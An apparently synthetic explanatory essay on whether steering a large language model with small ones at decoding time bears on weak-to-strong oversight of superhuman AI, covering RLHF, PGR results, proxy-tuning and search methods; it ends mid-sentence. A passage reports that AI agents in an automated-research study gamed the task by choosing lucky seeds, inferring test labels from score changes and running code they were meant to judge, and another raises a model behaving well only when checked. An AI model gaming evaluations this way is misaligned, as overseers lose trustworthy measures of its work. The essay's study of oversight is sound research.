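# Whether steering a large language model with small ones at decoding time bears on overseeing superhuman AI

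## The problem of supervising a stronger model, and the training experiments that study it

Large language models learn to write from very large collections of text, and their developers then use human judgement to shape how they behave. In the most common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. RLHF works to the extent that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can usually judge a summary of a news article, but a million-line program written by a system more capable than themselves would often be too difficult for them to evaluate.

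Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI start from that program in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether the system answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. If developers still train the system on human verdicts about such code, nobody knows how it will behave on the cases that no human could judge. They treat this as an instance of the general problem of how a weak supervisor can oversee a much more capable model.

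They had a small model train a large one and measured what the large one learned, an approach many groups have since followed. Other methods leave the large model unchanged and use much smaller models to shift its choice of words while it writes. Some researchers present this decoding-time steering as a form of weak-to-strong generalization too. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know something about how language models work and fairly exactly what the training experiments measured.

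### How language models produce text, and how developers tune them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 receive probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. This process is called decoding. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because that product is tiny for an answer of ordinary length, researchers use the answer's log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

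Pretraining sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, so that it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not readily follow instructions. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a task with two possible verdicts, such as "correct" and "incorrect", developers typically replace the model's last layer with one that outputs the probability of each verdict. They then minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the given label. A label can be hard ("correct") or soft ("correct" with probability 0.7).

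Tuning on preferences takes more steps. Raters choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a number, its reward, such that the difference between two rewards predicts the raters' choice. Equal rewards mean an even chance; a lead of 2 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Developers then tune the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

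where β sets how strongly the second term restrains the first. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For probabilities p and q over the same options, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the options. It equals zero when the two agree exactly. If one model gives two verdicts 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives them 0.5 each, the divergence of the first from the second is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The KL term keeps the tuned model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

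*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) gives the exact solution to this objective. At the optimum, the reward of an answer equals β times the difference between its log-probability under the tuned model and under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This difference, called the log-ratio, therefore gives an approximate reward for any text without a separate reward model. Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, it also provides a signal at every step of writing, which decoding-time steering requires.

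### Two responses to weak supervision

Ansh, writing on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two ways to handle a supervisor that is weaker than the system it oversees. Scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger. For example, a developer might have the system argue against a copy of itself or critique its own answers, so that a human judge sees flaws they would otherwise miss. The hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and the help given to the judge must grow as the system improves. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor weak and tries to get the strong model to learn the intended behavior from imperfect labels, so that it outperforms its supervisor.

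Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization can work together. In one of Ansh's examples, a model points out faults in two answers, a human rater compares the answers and records how confident the comparison is, and the reward model trains only on the confident comparisons. Ansh would treat both approaches as one research direction, although experiments on them have tended to need different conditions. Scalable oversight needs weak models that can follow instructions and take part in a debate, whereas research on generalization is most informative when the weak and strong models differ widely in capability.

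Not everyone keeps to this distinction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" for the whole task of aligning systems smarter than humans, and treats weak-to-strong training as a stand-in for that task. The narrower sense is more useful here because decoding-time steering does not improve a supervisor's judgement, so any relevance it has must come from generalization.

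### The founding experiment

No superhuman model was available to experiment on in 2023, so Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model. This lets researchers hide the correct answers from the stronger model while the small model supervises its training, then use those answers to grade it. Each experiment consists of three training runs.

1. A small pretrained model is fine-tuned on correct labels. It becomes the weak supervisor and then labels a fresh set of examples, with mistakes.
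2. A large pretrained model, the strong model, is fine-tuned on those flawed labels. In this role it is called the student.
3. A second copy of the large model is fine-tuned on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best that this model can be expected to do on the task.

The team summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

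Suppose the weak supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 75% and the strong ceiling on 85%. The student has covered 15 of the 25 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. A student no better than its supervisor scores zero, one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below zero.

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. "GPT-2-level" and similar descriptions refer to small members of that family, not to the older public models. The team tested them in three settings. The largest consisted of 22 standard language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, inference, sentiment and other subjects, each converted to binary classification. The weak supervisor trained on half of each dataset and produced soft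 labels for the other half. In the chess setting, models had to find the best next move in puzzles from the website Lichess. In the reward modelling setting, they had to predict which of two assistant answers human raters had preferred, using the proprietary comparisons used to train ChatGPT. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to alignment practice, because RLHF uses a reward model to represent human judgement.

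Plain fine-tuning on weak labels almost always produced a student better than its supervisor. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap, and PGR stayed above 20% even when supervisor and student differed most in compute. In chess, PGR could exceed 40% when the two were close in size, but it fell towards zero with the smallest supervisors and declined as the student grew. Some chess students did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning. PGR does not show this because it does not compare the student with the strong model before fine-tuning.

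Results were worst for reward modelling, where plain fine-tuning usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### The confidence loss and other improvements

A student that trains on flawed labels may learn the flaws. The remedy that helped most on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which changes the target the student trains towards:

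target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1

The usual cross-entropy loss then pulls the student towards this mixture. Suppose the weak supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being correct, while the student's own prediction is high enough to round to 1. With α at 0.75, the value the team used for its largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Because the target is now above 0.5, training strengthens the student's disagreement with its supervisor. The weight α rises from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels influence the student before its own predictions begin to count.

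With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small. The loss also relied on outside information, because the team set its rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "correct", which matched datasets they had balanced in advance. They describe this method as practical only for classification with few classes, which excludes the free-form writing that people mostly want from language models.

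For chess, the team instead trained through a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next. With two intermediate models, this bootstrapping kept accuracy rising where training the strong model directly on the weak model's labels had levelled off. It brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. Reward modelling improved by roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR when the strong model was first trained on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. Also stopping training at the best point, as judged by the correct labels, raised PGR to 30–40%, but the team called this cheating because a real weak supervisor would not have those labels.

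### Why a student can beat its teacher

The student is trained only to agree with a less accurate model, so its ability to outperform that model needs explaining. Burns and colleagues proposed that the weak labels mostly draw out something the student has already learned. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether code does what the user asked for. On this account, the supervisor has to indicate which of the student's existing distinctions is wanted, and it can do that with labels that are often wrong.

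Two of their measurements fit this account. For the largest models, a prompt with five worked examples came close to full fine-tuning on many tasks, so the relevant knowledge was easy to elicit. The second measurement used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity without altering the model. With correct labels, probes averaged 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. When the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe then trained on correct labels reached 78%. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the true distinction easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though the fine-tuned model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

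The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. In a synthetic test, the team flipped labels at random so that their overall accuracy equaled a weak model's, and the student far exceeded the accuracy of those labels. Random errors follow no pattern, so with enough examples the student learns the true rule, which is the only regularity to fit. When the team instead built a supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce perfectly, the student hardly improved on it. Ordinary weak models fall between these extremes. Surprisingly, larger students copied their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did.

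Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave this a mathematical form. Write E(student) and E(supervisor) for each model's divergence from the truth, and D for the divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's. For classification they proved that

E(supervisor) − C√D ≤ E(student) ≤ E(supervisor) + C√D

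where C is a positive constant. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor only as far as it disagrees with it. Yet D is the very quantity that training on weak labels reduces, so a training run that fully succeeds on its own terms removes the room for improvement. Disagreement does not guarantee a gain either, as the right-hand side shows: the student may depart from its supervisor in the wrong direction and end up worse.

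For regression, where the model predicts a number, Yao and colleagues extended an earlier result for squared error and found conditions under which the student must improve by at least D. In the squared-error case, we can picture the functions the student is able to represent as a region with no dents, with the truth inside it and the supervisor's flawed labels outside. The student learns the function in the region nearest to the labels, which is always closer to the truth than the labels are. The student improves because it cannot copy some of the supervisor's errors. If the region also contained the flawed labels, the student would reproduce them and gain nothing.

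This also explains why the length of training matters so much. In the 2023 experiments with wide gaps between teacher and student, the student's real accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical model with two simple image-processing networks. Given plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but overtraining could later undo part of the correction. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that training on weak labels does not yield a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges on the true answer as the data grow. In its framework, both sources of data are biased, and mixing them does not generally cancel the bias.

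### Where the analogy with superhuman models fails

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their set-up and the supervision of superhuman systems, and both could make the results look better than they should.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" identifies imitation saliency as one difference between its experiments and the supervision of a superhuman model. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, mistakes included. The students in the experiments had never practised predicting what a small language model would say, and the largest were the worst at it. If the students improved on their supervisors because they could not copy the supervisors' errors, a superhuman model with human supervisors may gain little. The paper tested an extreme case by adding the weak supervisor's verdict to every question, which made it trivial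 to copy. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) dropped to 0.2% for plain fine-tuning and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with around 20% and 80% on the original tasks. Real supervision would rarely be so easy to imitate, but the result shows that the gain depends heavily on imitation being hard.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text includes people answering science questions, judging excuses and discussing the feelings expressed in reviews, so it already contained examples of human-level performance on tasks much like those in the tests. It would not contain examples of superhuman performance. A superhuman ability might instead arise from reinforcement learning or other training, and be harder to draw out with weak labels. To test this, the team used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label pictures for newer vision models that had learned from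 images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, and the two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, with PGRs of 58% and 42%. Some abilities can thus be elicited without having been demonstrated in training, although humans also do well at recognising objects in photographs.

Neither test settles what effect human errors would have, because no human acted as the weak supervisor. As an intermediate step, the team suggested testing whether third-grade pupils supervising the strongest available models would give similar results.

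### What later experiments recovered

Later work has raised PGR in particular settings, but PGR still varies between tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) observed that a strong model does not need a weak teacher for questions it can already answer. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the strong model can answer a question correctly. When that probability was high, the model trained on its own answer; otherwise it trained on the weak teacher's label, smoothed by the labels of similar questions. The strong model was Qwen-14B, and the teacher was GPT-2 in one set of runs and the more capable Qwen-1.8B in another. The datasets covered science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA).

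| Teacher and method | PGR on SciQ | PGR on BoolQ | PGR on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain fine-tuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-2, selective method | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B, plain fine-tuning | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, selective method | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

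The confidence loss, the standout method of 2023, made the student worse than its teacher on BoolQ when the teacher was GPT-2. The selective method did best in every comparison, but on BoolQ it still finished about 21 percentage points of accuracy below the ceiling. Its classifier learned from questions with known correct answers, taken from other datasets, so the method's success depends on the student's self-assessment carrying over to new subjects. Lang and colleagues report that it did in their tests.

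The table also shows why a PGR should be read alongside the underlying scores. Plain fine-tuning on SciQ gave nearly the same PGR with both teachers, but the student's accuracy exceeded the teacher's by 13.2 points with GPT-2 and by 4.3 points with Qwen-1.8B, because the better teacher left less room for improvement.

Other studies examined when the gain disappears. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied data in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer and only a minority of examples break the pattern. According to their theory, if the minority makes up the same share of the teacher's training data and of the data the teacher labels, the student always improves on the teacher, given enough labels. As the two shares move apart, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and can vanish. Retraining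 the student on the examples it was most confident about helped repair the failures. *Trust Functions* (2026), surveying earlier work, describes a persistent gap between students of weak teachers and models trained on correct labels. It attributes the gap to inherited mistakes and to distinctions that the teacher's representation cannot express, and warns that confident errors do the most damage when the new data differ from the old. Humans supervising a superhuman system would presumably face such a difference, since they can provide good labels only for the easier cases.

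*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* aims to reduce noise in the training text as it is generated. It compares a small model before and after preference tuning, generates text that favours the tokens tuning made more likely, and trains a larger model on that text. Models of 3 billion parameters taught models of 7 and 8 billion, with an average gain of about 16.5% over the larger models before this training on two benchmarks of instruction following. The jump in size is small, and the larger models had already been instruction-tuned by their developers, so pretraining leakage is a more serious worry here than in 2023. The results do show that the log-ratio between two small models' token probabilities can provide a useful training signal for a larger model.

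Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a chat model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and a base model with 4 billion as the student, both from the Qwen family. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

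Much of this success came from using the strong model's internals. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used no labels to find a direction in the strong model's activity that behaved like a marker of truth, then trusted the weak labels mainly where they agreed with it. Another, at 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the similarities between examples in the strong model's representations. We would expect these results if weak labels work by elicitation, which also suggests that such methods are limited by what the strong model can already do. Of the two methods that the researchers tested on new subjects, the better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the other recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made performance worse in coding. Wen and colleagues traced that failure to the method's reliance on the strong model's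 untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

The agents reached 0.97 with feedback that came from the correct answers, since they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. A supervisor of a superhuman system would have no such feedback. Some agents gamed the task by selecting lucky random seeds, working out individual test labels from changes in the score, or running the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The results on new subjects are better evidence than the 0.97, though the researchers allowed the settings to be retuned there too.

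In one test that approached real conditions, Wen and colleagues applied another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people find helpful. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They tried only one simple way of asking for the model's preferences and suspect that it didn't draw them out well enough. Still, the 2023 methods also did worst at predicting which chat answers people prefer, and this is the task that alignment training most needs to get right.

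### Four questions about steering

Decoding-time steering adjusts a large model's word choices without retraining it, using the log-ratio between a small model's probabilities before and after tuning. Whether results obtained this way are relevant to overseeing superhuman AI depends on four questions.

- Does steering transfer alignment, so that the combined system pursues the intended aim even where the small models cannot judge the outcome? Or does it borrow capability, with the large model supplying knowledge in the service of aims the small models could have enforced by themselves?
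- Does it presuppose good answers in the strong model? The elicitation account implies that weak labels need something to draw out, and a method that never changes the weights may depend on it even more.
- What does it offer against a strong model that behaves well where it expects to be checked and pursues another aim elsewhere? Burns and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that base models do not start out deceptive.
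- Why do researchers count its results as evidence about alignment at all, when most of what they measure is how well a model performs on tasks that people already know how to mark?

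## How small models steer a large one while it writes

A small model and a tuned version of it form a guide pair. Both run alongside the large model while it generates text, and the log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to that text shifts the large model's choice of words or selects among its drafts.

### Why the log-ratio works as a reward

The link between log-ratio and reward follows from the preference-tuning objective in a few steps. Fix one prompt, and write r(y) for the reward of an answer y and U(y) for the probability that the untuned model gives it. If P stands for any candidate tuned model, the quantity to maximise is

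Σ P(y) × r(y) − β × Σ P(y) × log(P(y)/U(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. Now define one particular set of probabilities, T:

T(y) = U(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The number Z makes these probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and putting the result into the objective makes U cancel out, which leaves

β × log Z − β × KL(P ‖ T)

Z does not depend on P, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when P equals T. T is therefore the best possible tuned model, and rearranging its definition gives the reward:

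r(y) = β × log(T(y)/U(y)) + β × log Z

Suppose a prompt has only two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, the untuned model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The best tuned model then gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratios of tuned to untuned probability are about 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. The term with Z shifts both log-ratios by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which answer ranks higher.

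A real tuned model only approximates T, so its log-ratio estimates the reward. Developers can obtain a guide pair by tuning a small model against an existing reward model. They can also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model and trains the language model so that its log-ratio predicts which of two answers people chose.

The log-ratio depends only on the text, so the guide pair can score answers that a different model wrote. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, point out that the model which defines the reward and the model which limits the search need not be the same. Steering then means maximising the average log-ratio while staying close to the large model. If L(y) is the large model's probability for an answer, the same algebra gives

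steered probability of y = L(y) × (T(y)/U(y))^α, rescaled to add up to 1

where α is the steering strength. It grows as the penalty for departing from the large model shrinks. Nobody can compute this directly, because the rescaling runs over every possible answer. Practical methods approximate it by adjusting token probabilities or by generating several drafts and keeping the ones that score well.

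Discarding poor drafts early requires a score for unfinished text. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that begin with it, and applying this to T and U shows that

log(T(opening)/U(opening)) = log(average of exp(r/β) over the untuned model's ways of finishing) − log Z

Suppose β = 1 and the untuned small model would finish an opening half the time with an answer worth 2 and half the time with one worth 0. The first term is then log((7.39 + 1)/2), or about 1.43. For an opening that always leads to an answer worth 0, the first term is 0. The log-ratio therefore separates the two openings before either answer is complete. Zhou and colleagues take this property from earlier work by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues concede that the steered system may not reach the predicted value, because the score is calculated as if the small model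 finished the answer, when the large one does.

### Adding the log-ratio to the large model's logits

The simplest method works one token at a time:

steered logit = large model's logit + α × (tuned small model's logit − untuned small model's logit)

After the softmax, this has the same effect as multiplying each of the large model's token probabilities by (tuned/untuned)^α and rescaling. Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens and α is 1:

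| Token | Large model | Tuned small model | Untuned small model | Tuned ÷ untuned | Large × ratio | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.525 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.865, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The large model alone made A twice as likely as B, but after steering, B is more than twice as likely as A. C gains slightly from the rescaling, although tuning did not change the small model's probability for C. The probabilities of A, B and C would be about 0.43, 0.45 and 0.11 at α = 0.5, and 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09 at α = 2.

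If the untuned small model replaces the large one and α is 1, the formula gives exactly the tuned small model's probabilities. With any other large model, it only approximates the optimum for whole answers, because the total used for rescaling (0.865 here) changes with the text written so far.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call this method proxy-tuning and fix α at 1 in their main experiments. Mitchell and colleagues had applied the same formula in 2023 under the name emulated fine-tuning, with 1/β as the strength. Both groups drew on DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling the attributes of generated text. According to Liu and colleagues, Mitchell's group used the formula mainly to separate the effects of larger-scale pretraining from those of instruction-tuning, while their own study tested how well it performs on standard benchmarks.

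The main experiment in "Tuning Language Models by Proxy" steered the untuned Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its untuned original. It compared the steered models with Meta's own chat versions of the large models on open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), arithmetic word problems (GSM), prompts that invite hateful continuations (ToxiGen), and misleading questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form (TruthfulQA).

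| System | AlpacaFarm win rate | GSM accuracy | ToxiGen, share toxic | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model (tuned guide) | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 81.3% |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat model | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |

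Averaged over the five measures, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version, and 91% at 13B. But results varied widely at 70B, where it closed only about half the gap on word problems and scored higher than the chat version on open-ended TruthfulQA. The 88% is not comparable with the performance gap recovered (PGR) in the training experiments, because PGR starts from the weak supervisor rather than the untuned large model.

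The guide, a 7B chat model, was already strong on these tasks. It won 82.5% of its AlpacaFarm comparisons, while the untuned 70B model won only 3.7%, because an untuned model seldom treats an instruction as something to follow. The steered 70B model scored 5.5 points higher than the guide on AlpacaFarm and 9 points higher on word problems.

Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the chat version, though it scored one point lower on informativeness. As they raised the steering strength α, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4. They think strong steering makes the model decline to answer more often, so some of the gain in truthfulness may come from caution.

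Two further experiments used small models trained on examples of a task, trivia questions in one and word problems in the other. The steered 70B model scored 62.7% on TriviaQA, close to the 63.1% of a directly tuned 70B model. On word problems it scored 53.9%, against 67.9% for the directly tuned model. The word-problem training examples used an unusual format, with four hash signs before the final answer. More than 99.7% of the steered models' answers followed this format, although only the small tuned model was trained on those examples.

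Steering worked less well for programming. The guide was a 7B Llama model that had continued its pretraining on code. It raised the 70B model's score from 62.0% to 70.7% on CodexEval, where a system must write a Python function from a description, and from 43.9% to 50.6% on a set of problems from StackOverflow. But the guide scored 68.9% and 53.6% on its own, so adding the 70B model helped slightly on CodexEval and hurt on the StackOverflow problems. A steered 13B model scored below the guide on both. Proxy-tuning can also be written as the tuned small model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models, which helps explain the result. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference, which reflects general pretraining, does not help a model that has already specialised.

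One experiment steered a large model with small models that were worse at the task. GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021, so Liu and colleagues continued pretraining a 7B model on newer articles and used it to steer GPT-3.5 on 3,531 multiple-choice questions about recent news. They retrieved articles relevant to the questions, which made the small model better informed than ordinary web data would have. The updated small model scored 37.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 54.2% on its own. Steering raised GPT-3.5 to 56.5%, which they describe as an instance of weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so the test was limited to picking one of four letters.

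The method depends on the large model's owner for access to its probabilities. It also needs all three models to share a vocabulary, because it subtracts logits token by token. If one model has a single token for "world" and another builds the word from two pieces, the subtraction has no meaning. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around the vocabulary problem for the kind of tokenizer that most open models use. Its system, ByteSampler, lists the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far and adds up the probabilities of those that continue with the same byte, which is roughly one character. Any two models then make predictions over the same small set of bytes, so the log-ratio from one family can steer a model from another. The computation adds 0.72 tokens of inference on average, but a system that writes byte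 by byte adds this much for every byte. ByteSampler still requires the large model's probabilities.

### Searching with the log-ratio

Weak-to-strong search uses the guide pair to choose among texts the large model writes, without changing the large model's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues call the procedure chunk-level beam search. Its three settings are the number of drafts to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each draft (K), and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

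1. Begin with W empty drafts.
2. For each draft, sample K continuations of L tokens from the large model. This gives W × K longer drafts.
3. Compute the log-ratio of every longer draft, from its first token to its last, and keep the W drafts with the highest values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the drafts that remain are complete, then return the one with the highest log-ratio.

With W and K both at 2, the guide pair scores four drafts at a time. If their log-ratios are 3.1, 2.8, 1.2 and −0.4, the search keeps the first two, even if both extend the same earlier draft.

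The guide pair doesn't need to share the large model's vocabulary, because the system converts each draft to plain text and splits it again with the small models' own tokenizer. The method doesn't need access to the large model's probabilities either, because it only draws samples. Sampling also takes the place of the KL penalty, because every continuation comes from the large model, and choosing the best of K samples can make any particular continuation at most K times as likely as it was. A larger W × K and a smaller L strengthen the steering, but they also require more computation and increase the risk of over-optimisation, where text scores well without being good.

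If W is 1 and L is large enough that the first round completes every answer, the procedure becomes best-of-N sampling, which generates N whole answers and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N is therefore the natural comparison, because it uses the same guide pair but doesn't discard partial answers along the way.

In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to steer models ranging from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large to Llama-3-8B. They tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews or summarise Reddit posts, using preferences generated by an automatic "gold" reward model that also graded all outputs. For summaries, search beat best-of-N and emulated fine-tuning and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models, most of which already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2. For film reviews, emulated fine-tuning with a carefully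 chosen strength did slightly better than search where it was applicable. The team suggests that sentiment depends on single words, such as "love" in place of "hate", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. Consistent with this, short continuations worked best for sentiment and intermediate ones for summaries, which also benefited from keeping more drafts during the search.

The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4-turbo wrote the competing answers and judged which answer was better, and win rates were corrected for answer length. The team used two existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, to guide models already tuned to follow instructions. Alone, the tuned Zephyr model won 13.2% of its comparisons and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%.

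| Steered model | No steering | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

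Search improved every model with either pair. A guide that wins about one comparison in ten can help a model that wins one in three because the win rate measures only how well the guide writes. Steering depends on whether the log-ratio ranks the large model's drafts in the right order. Beam search without a guide pair brought no consistent gain (34.4% to 34.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and a loss for the 8B model), so the improvement comes from the small models' signal.

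The search procedure's contribution is less clear. With Zephyr as the guide, best-of-N accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points that Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained and 3.6 of the 4.1 points that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct gained. Zhou and colleagues call their advantage over best-of-N on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct significant, but with Zephyr it is half a point, and chance alone can move a win rate over 805 prompts by more than that. The interface to this model charges for the whole text again at every call, so they had to use 100-token continuations, which left few opportunities to prune. The Tulu results are better evidence for search, which raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 3 points while best-of-N slightly lowered it.

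Emulated fine-tuning had almost no effect here. Where the vocabularies matched, Llama-2-70B-Chat's score went from 16.2% to 15.5% with Zephyr and to 16.6% with Tulu. Proxy-tuning uses the same formula and gained more than 80 points on AlpacaFarm, but it started from untuned models that could barely follow an instruction. Zhou and colleagues observe that when the large model can already follow instructions, adding the small models' logits mostly pulls its performance towards theirs.

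All of these tasks concern preferences, and the team left open whether search would help on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics or code. In a preliminary experiment, they used the GPT-2 pair's log-ratio as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, which, unlike search, changes the large model's weights. The larger models learned faster when rewarded every few tokens than when rewarded at the end of each text.

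### A small model that writes the opening

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, have the small model write part of the answer instead of using the log-ratio. They took the first 100 tokens of good answers to more than 700 prompts and compared each opening with nine from an untuned large model. The large model gave the good openings only moderate probability, but it produced better answers when it continued from them. Each further token of a good answer also became easier for it to predict, with the steepest improvement at the start.

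In weak-to-strong decoding, a tuned model with 3 billion parameters begins the answer, and the large untuned model computes the probability of each drafted token. Once the geometric mean of the last six probabilities reaches 0.8, the large model writes the rest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's length-controlled win rate from 2.5% to 23.7%. The best competing method, which puts carefully written examples into the prompt, reached 9.8%. Scores on mathematics and code stayed level or rose slightly, and generation took about as long as with the large model alone.

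Some of that gain comes from the text the small model writes itself, since AlpacaEval scores rose when a stricter threshold had it write more of the answer. On mathematics the switch comes early, and the score depends mostly on the model that finishes the answer. On grade-school word problems, the 3B model scored 77.3% alone and Gemma-2-2B scored 33.6% alone. When the 3B model wrote the openings and Gemma-2-2B finished, the combination scored only 39.1%.

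### Tree search and sparse steering

Chunk-level beam search discards a draft for good once its score falls behind. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, replace it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go, which can return to a branch it had neglected. Each node of the tree is a partial answer. In every round the system selects a promising node, has the strong model extend it in several ways, scores each extension with the guide pair's log-ratio, and passes the best score back to the nodes above. To choose a node it computes

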